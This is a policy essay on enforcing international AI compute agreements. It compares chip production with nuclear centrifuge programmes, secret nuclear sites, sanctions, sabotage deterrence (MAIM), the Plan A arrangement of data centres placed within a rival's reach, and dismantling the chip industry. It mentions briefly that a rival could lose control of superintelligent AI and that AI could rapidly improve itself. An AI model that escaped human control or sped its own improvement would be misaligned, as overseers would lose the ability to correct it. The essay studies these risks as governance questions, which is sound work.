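
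Around 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Union Carbide to find out how hard gas centrifuges were to develop. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component and ran a group of linked centrifuges at 80% efficiency within 15 months. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers, a few dozen technicians and a single diesel generator. In 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

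The 15 months are a best case, because Union Carbide had Zippe's design to work from and already ran enrichment plants for the American government. The time also covers only the centrifuges. The company's estimates for other countries, which the National Security Archive published, include the years needed to reach a weapon:

| Type of country | Examples | Estimate in 1960 | Estimate in 1964 | 1964, with knowledge of American work |
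|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

By these estimates, keeping American work secret would delay a country with some industry by two or three years. Secrecy was more valuable against countries with little industry, but only if nobody else helped them.

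Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, took a much less alarming view a year before Kemp's article. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he counted 17 serious attempts to build nuclear weapons. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. If technology were the main obstacle, later projects should have been faster. Hymans blames political leaders who overruled or intimidated their scientists. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium.

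Kemp largely accepts this. He told MIT News that running a research programme is still hard, and that supply controls can make it harder for governments that are bad at it, such as Libya's. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), adds in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that controls slow a state down because it has to develop and debug everything itself. Jenkins still agrees that governments should rely less on controls and more on influencing what states want.

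Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation, because bad designs slowed the buyers and their purchases exposed them. His argument is convincing for Iran and Libya, but it doesn't address Kemp's main concern, a state that buys nothing. Kemp has shown that many countries could obtain a first weapon using a simple centrifuge of their own design, but not that they would, and none is known to have done so. Management problems are also a poor safeguard against China, which tested its first bomb nine years after starting its project. Hymans attributes that speed to a general who let the experts make the decisions.

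### How long secret nuclear sites stayed secret

The IAEA inspects nuclear material in almost every country without nuclear weapons. Until the 1990s its inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. They visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha regularly during the 1980s, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same site. Much of that work used calutrons, electromagnetic machines of a design developed for the Manhattan Project. Export officials had largely ignored calutrons because they considered the technology obsolete.

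| Site or programme | Work began | Became public | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | About nine years | Defectors and inspectors after the Gulf War |
| Natanz, Iran | Programme by 1987, site about 2000 | August 2002 | Over 15 years for the programme, about two for the site | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | September 2009 | About three years | Western intelligence |
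| Reactor near Dair Alzour, Syria | About 2001 | 2007–2008 | About six years | Israeli intelligence, including photographs from inside |

Intelligence agencies sometimes knew about secret nuclear sites before the public did. They had watched Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom, for some time before Iran declared it to the IAEA. The American, British and French leaders jointly announced it four days after that declaration. But satellite images alone were not enough to identify Syria's reactor. American analysts had seen the building but did not recognise what it was, because the Syrians had disguised its shape. Israel bombed it in September 2007.

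Routine inspections exposed none of the four, but inspections were much more useful once the inspectors knew where to look. At Natanz, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. In Syria, they examined the paperwork for a large purchase of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the government said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Syria had also cancelled the remaining deliveries after the reactor was destroyed.

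Iraq's programme so alarmed governments that in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. States that sign it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for particles of nuclear material. They could already request special inspections under the older rules, but a request amounted to a public accusation, and North Korea refused one in 1993. More than 140 countries now apply the protocol.

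Baker finds no known major failure of the system in countries where the protocol is in force. This is encouraging, but few of those countries are known to have tried to cheat. Iraq's programme predated the protocol, Syria never adopted it, and Iran applied it voluntarily from late 2003 until early 2006. Major work on Fordow seems to have started soon after Iran stopped applying the protocol, which may mean that the protocol had deterred that work. It may also mean that states drop the protocol when they have something to hide.

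North Korea, which had left the system, installed about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon within about 18 months of expelling inspectors. It showed them to the American physicist Siegfried Hecker in November 2010. Satellites photographed the site constantly, but North Korea had put the machines in an existing building.

### Where chips differ from centrifuges

A small chip line is not enormously larger than the centrifuge plant that Levin and colleagues described. The figures for the chip line are the earlier estimates for a hidden fab processing 1,500 wafers a month:

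| | Centrifuge plant, at least one weapon a year | Small chip line |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | Up to 3,000 m² | About 10,000 m² of clean room |
| Electricity | 0.5–8.4 MW | 10–20 MW |
| Staff | A few dozen | Several hundred |
| Equipment | Many copies of one fairly simple machine | Nearly every type of machine in a full-size fab |
| Time to misuse a declared plant | Days | About five months from wafer to working chip |

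Equipment matters more than size. A country with good machine shops can make a basic centrifuge and, once it works, make a thousand like it. But a chip line needs many different machines, and production stops if any of them fails. Kemp's argument therefore does not apply to most countries' ability to make AI chips, and will not for many years.

China is the exception, because its companies are learning to make the whole set. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists local chip manufacture and the use of older chips as ways to evade monitoring based on customs records. A centrifuge programme that buys nothing abroad escapes procurement monitoring in the same way.

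Centrifuges also age differently from chips. The output of Urenco's machines rose from at most one unit of enrichment work a year to nearly 100, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, though the old ones can still enrich uranium for a bomb. A country with old chips falls behind its rivals, as the Soviet Union did. But if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, old chips become more useful each year as algorithms improve, whereas a bomb needs about as much uranium as it did decades ago.

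A compute threshold that 7 nm chips can break would recreate the conditions Kemp described, in which the required technology stays the same while more countries become able to make it. SMIC's 7 nm chips depend on a kind of lithography machine that ASML introduced around 2007. Centrifuges took roughly 10 to 25 years to go from Zippe's design to something most industrial countries could build. Chipmaking will probably take much longer to spread that far because it needs so many more inputs.

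Today's data centres are closer in power density to the old diffusion plants than to centrifuge plants. A data centre with 10,000 H100e uses about 10 MW on 2,000 m², or 5,000 W per square metre. That is half the power density of a diffusion plant and about 30 times that of a centrifuge plant. More efficient chips do not by themselves reduce this density, since owners can pack them more tightly. But if a violation needed only 100 chips, the site would use about 100 kW, less than the smallest centrifuge plant in the 1964 study.

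Inspectors would also have less to find. Uranium is rare and radioactive, and inspectors can tell what a building was for from a few particles wiped onto a cloth. An AI chip leaves no comparable trace once someone has removed it. A trained model is easier to hide than either, because it is a file its owner can copy.

Kemp proposes addressing the reasons states want weapons, which would be harder with AI. Most governments have decided they are better off without nuclear weapons, but nearly all want AI chips for ordinary economic reasons, so a norm against owning the chips is unrealistic. A norm against particular uses has a closer precedent in countries such as Sweden and Italy, which developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Other governments could trust that restraint partly because building a weapon would have required further steps that inspectors might notice. A data centre, however,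 can switch from a permitted training run to a forbidden one without changing the building.

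## Cutting off or stopping a state that defects

States that detect a violation can try to stop it by refusing to supply the defecting state, putting financial pressure on it, or sabotaging or bombing its data centres. Refusing to supply it mostly prevents it from adding computing power, because the chips it already has will keep working for years. Sabotage and bombing act much faster, but a country with its own fabs can rebuild, and a nuclear power can retaliate.

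### How fast each measure works

The mildest measure is to stop selling chips. If chips last five years on average, a country that gets no new ones still has half its computing power after three and a half years. That decline is far too slow to interrupt a training run lasting a few months. Cloud companies can cut off rented computing within hours, but a state that plans to defect will avoid depending on them.

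If the state makes its own chips, foreign suppliers can stop repairing its machines and sending spare parts. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese fabs would be struggling to operate within six months of this. A wafer takes about five months to become a working chip, so the supply of finished chips might not fall sharply for almost a year. Fabs could hold out longer by stockpiling parts or stripping some machines to repair others. Russian airlines have used these methods, and bought parts through other countries, to keep most of their Western aircraft flying since 2022. Switching machines off remotely would be quicker. ASML has reportedly told officials that it can do this to TSMC's EUV machines, but China has no ASML EUV machines in production.

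Withholding materials could work sooner. Most photoresists expire within about a year, so even a fab with full stores would run short by then. The effect depends on which material suppliers withhold. South Korea, for example, replaced Japanese acid much faster than Japanese EUV resist. A state can prepare by stockpiling materials that last, such as polysilicon.

Financial sanctions put pressure on a government but leave its computers running. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and American and European governments later cut off much of the country's banking and oil trade. By the time Iran agreed to limit enrichment in November 2013, it had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000.

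Saboteurs can stop a data centre within hours by attacking its software, cooling or power supply, but most of the chips may survive. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an interruption they lose only the work done since the last copy and the time repairs take. Sabotage that covertly damages the model could set them back months, because they might not notice it until training ends.

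Bombing a data centre delays a state only until it replaces the destroyed chips. The world's AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a country that lost 90% of its computing power could rebuild it in 23 months, if its supplies continued. Attacking fabs causes a longer delay because they take longer to replace. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that manufacturers need years to add capacity, even though demand far exceeds supply. But attacking fabs does nothing about the chips already installed, which are the ones that matter in an emergency.

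The government could also give its surviving chips to the project that others wanted to stop. Suppose the project uses 20% of the country's chips, and a strike destroys half of the country's total. If the government then gives the project 90% of the remaining chips, the project will have 45% of the original total, more than twice what it had before the strike.

### A small importer, a middle power and China

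How well a quarantine works depends mainly on what the country can make for itself. The table shows how much of its original computing power each country would have if it could import no more chips and chips lasted five years on average. China starts with about 2 million H100e, roughly what it had at the end of 2025, and makes 500,000 a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei chips made with Chinese memory in 2026.

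| Country | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small importer with no chip industry | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| Middle power with parts in stock for a year of replacements | 100% | 67% | 45% |
| China, if its fabs keep running | 105% | 111% | 116% |
| China, if its fabs stop after a year | 105% | 70% | 47% |

Suppliers have the most power over a small importer, but they have to use it before they deliver the chips. An importer with 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. A ban that began on the first day would leave it with about 8% fewer chips by the end of the run.

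A middle power with packaging plants can assemble chips from the processor dies and high-bandwidth memory it has in stock, which delays the decline until they run out. Older fabs help less. A 28 nm fab could make AI processors, but they would be slow and use a lot of electricity. The country's best protection may be that others depend on what it sells. Malaysia, for example, does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, so cutting it off would also disrupt other countries' chip supply.

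Denying China chips and memory would hold its computing power roughly steady if its own production stayed at the 2026 rate. It would do much less later. At the output in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei could replace China's entire 2025 stock of computing power in two months or less. The only nonviolent way to reduce China's computing power would then be to cut off chipmaking tools and materials, which would work only if its fabs still needed foreign suppliers.

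### China's power to retaliate

China can impose a quarantine of its own. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also produces nearly all new gallium, which is used in radio and power chips, and much of the world's germanium, which is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses.

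China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, the month before the Netherlands began requiring them for advanced DUV machines. China banned the sale of both materials to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after the United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory.

| Materials | China's measure | What followed | Status in early December 2026 |
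|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, germanium, antimony | Ban on exports to the United States, December 2024 | Higher prices, and more antimony arriving through Thailand and Mexico | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | Case-by-case licences, April 2025 | Chinese magnet exports down by about three-quarters in May from a year earlier | In force |
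| Five more rare earths, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Licences, announced October 2025 | A trade truce within weeks | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Beijing suspended its gallium ban for a year in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension by only two months, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on sales to American military users stayed in place. The rare-earth suspension also got two more months, which AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes as preserving part of a deal between Presidents Trump and Xi. Beijing is still negotiating a broader trade agreement, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension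 of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), and short extensions preserve the threat of renewed controls during the talks.

These controls worked faster than a ban on chips would. Within two months of the April 2025 rules, Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets. The rules also weakened American chip controls. Washington restricted sales of chip design software to China in late May, then lifted the restriction in early July as part of a deal to restore rare-earth supplies. Washington also allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again that month, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to the same deal.

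This is good evidence that China can break an economic quarantine during a trade dispute, but weaker evidence that it could do so in an emergency, because a government that feared for its country's survival would probably accept some idle car factories. The harder problem is keeping a coalition together. Beijing needs to persuade only one essential supplier, such as the Netherlands or Japan, that taking part would hurt it too much. Those countries could reduce their exposure, but only slowly. After China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to lower China's share of its rare earth supply from about 90% to about 60%.

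### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If a quarantine is too slow, states might prevent a violation by threatening to wreck the project, since a state that expects its rivals to disable a project has less reason to start it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the United States and China already face this threat from each other. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They say no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.

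The paper describes a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Next come overt cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally large-scale attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They also think the state under attack has no good way to protect its data centres. Nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

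For the threat to work, other states have to act in time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to attack < time the project still needs

A huge national project is easy to detect because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, it would be visible to satellites. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months, and Iran hid its Fordow enrichment plant for much longer than that. Once training ends, the state can copy the model elsewhere, so destroying the data centre no longer removes it. Deterrence by sabotage therefore becomes less reliable as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

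Even with good intelligence, states may disagree about when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but AI has no equivalent signal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario AI 2040: Plan A, compares this to a nuclear stand-off in which a panel of quarrelling experts must decide whether anyone has launched. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the uncertainty by having states declare in advance how they would escalate and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might eventually inspect a site and keep its secrets by reporting only whether it complied. These measures would help, but they need much of the same cooperation as a treaty.

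Critics also doubt that a state would attack a nuclear power over a training run. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes relying on cyberattacks. Training runs are unpredictable, so a covert attack can look like bad luck and may not provoke retaliation. But a government that blames bad luck has no reason to stop trying, so covert sabotage is better at delaying a project than at deterring one.

Critics also say that sabotage only buys time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the stand-off should not last for decades, and expect the risk of sabotage to push states towards verification. They also argue that a voluntary moratorium on AI development could not be enforced without verification and the threat of force. Their position is closer to that of treaty advocates than it seems, because MIRI's draft treaty would also let members go beyond sanctions and disrupt a violator's AI development.

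### What attacks on nuclear sites achieved

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes several times, with air strikes and cyberattacks. The results give some idea of how long an attack can delay a programme.

| Date | Attack | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1981 | Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor | Ended work on that reactor | Iraq expanded a secret enrichment programme from a few hundred staff to several thousand |
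| 1991 | An American-led coalition bombs Iraqi nuclear sites during the Gulf War | Ended the programme, together with inspections | Inspectors found and dismantled much that the bombing had missed |
| September 2007 | Israel bombs a reactor in Syria | Apparently permanent | Syria did not retaliate or, as far as anyone knows, rebuild |
| 2009–2010 | The Stuxnet computer worm damages about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | Probably months | Iran replaced the machines and kept expanding |
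| 2020–2021 | An explosion and a power cut at Natanz, which Iran blamed on Israel | Probably months | Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | Official American estimates from a few months to two years | Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base, and suspended cooperation with inspectors |

The Syrian attack worked best, probably because Syria had one reactor and had needed North Korean help to build it. Iraq and Iran had scientists who could start again, and both turned to methods or places that were harder to attack. After Iraq lost a war, inspectors with the power to go anywhere in the country accomplished more than the bombing had.

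The 2025 strikes also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Inspectors had known that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, but after the strikes they could no longer verify where it was. A strike on a suspected AI site could have the same effect if the state then expelled inspectors and moved its remaining chips. The strikes did not settle the dispute either, since the United States and Israel were attacking Iran again by March 2026.

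Iran's response that month included drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a target list with dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. The attacks support the claim that data centres are vulnerable. They also show that a much weaker state can retaliate in kind, especially when its enemy's companies have built data centres nearby.

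A small importer of AI chips would be roughly like Syria, because it could not replace what it lost without outside help. China would be more like Iran, but with far more industry and many more sites. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have when other countries attacked them.

### Data centres that a rival can disable

Plan A tries to make destroying a rival's computing power quick and bloodless by arranging for it in advance. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each could then destroy the other's data centres without bombing its homeland. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. Plan A calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

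The plan needs such a safeguard because it slows software progress while letting computing power grow. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, calculates that computing power would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the scenario's estimate, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

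Other countries would therefore have to detect a violation and respond within days or hours. By then, the defector might have disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its models to another site. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from the data centres it owns abroad, so that it cannot defend them. Involving more countries would complicate enforcement. If Europe put some of its data centres within China's reach and some within America's, neither China nor America could stop Europe alone.

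Forethought worries most that nobody would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence, but here it would keep China from destroying American data centres after the United States cheated, because China would lose its own in return. China would also fall further behind. In 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much once both had lost their new data centres and gone back to older chips in storage. A full response would also have to target fabs and robot factories, which by then would make up most of the economy.

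Forethought's possible fixes include letting a highly reliable AI system destroy the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone checked it.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a government could use the arrangement in unrelated disputes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by triggering mutual destruction even if nobody had cheated. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before they reach that point. A Plan A co-author replied that openness and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the current situation, and that the team would welcome better rules.

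### Dismantling the chip industry

The main alternative is to remove the computing power altogether. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay from April 2026, proposes that governments close the most advanced fabs and buy out their owners. They would also buy back undeclared chips, perhaps well above market price, and watch former industry employees in case they started again. The essay argues that consumers would give up little except AI, because phones and laptops have improved slowly over the past decade.

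An older essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, explains why states could do this. Fabs had become so expensive that only five companies could make chips at 20 to 22 nm, compared with about 20 at 130 nm. If the fabs disappeared, engineers would still know how to make chips, but could produce only small, expensive batches. The essay also warns that more expensive computing would slow economic growth and hurt poor countries, harms that the newer proposal largely leaves out.

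Dismantling has a clear advantage if the agreement fails, as agreements often do. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. After dismantling, a state that wanted to race ahead would first have to rebuild fabs, which would take years and be hard to hide, whereas under Plan A it would already have the chips. Forethought prefers a middle course, in which governments ban new fabs and additional computing power but let software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later, but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy chips worth trillions of dollars. The weakness of this approach is that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does.

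The strongest argument against dismantling is that scarcity makes a small hidden stock more valuable. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100e. If the rest of the world has 200 million, the hidden project has a 2,000th as much computing power. If research speed again grows with the square root of computing power, the project moves about 45 times more slowly than the rest of the world combined. If governments keep only a million monitored chips, the project has a tenth of their computing power and moves about a third as fast. The project could then overtake the governments if they slowed their own research.

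But dismantling slows everyone else without speeding up the hidden project, which can no longer copy their advances as easily. The project's chips also wear out, and nobody is making new ones. Dismantling is therefore a poor choice for a government that mainly fears falling behind a rival, but a better one for a government that fears what any country's AI might do.

Agreement would also be hardest to reach with China, which has spent heavily on fabs and toolmakers so that no foreign government can cut off its chips. A buyout would compensate the companies but not replace that security. According to the 2026 essay itself, the proposal becomes less effective as chipmaking technology spreads and more advanced chips accumulate, because governments are more likely to miss some of them.
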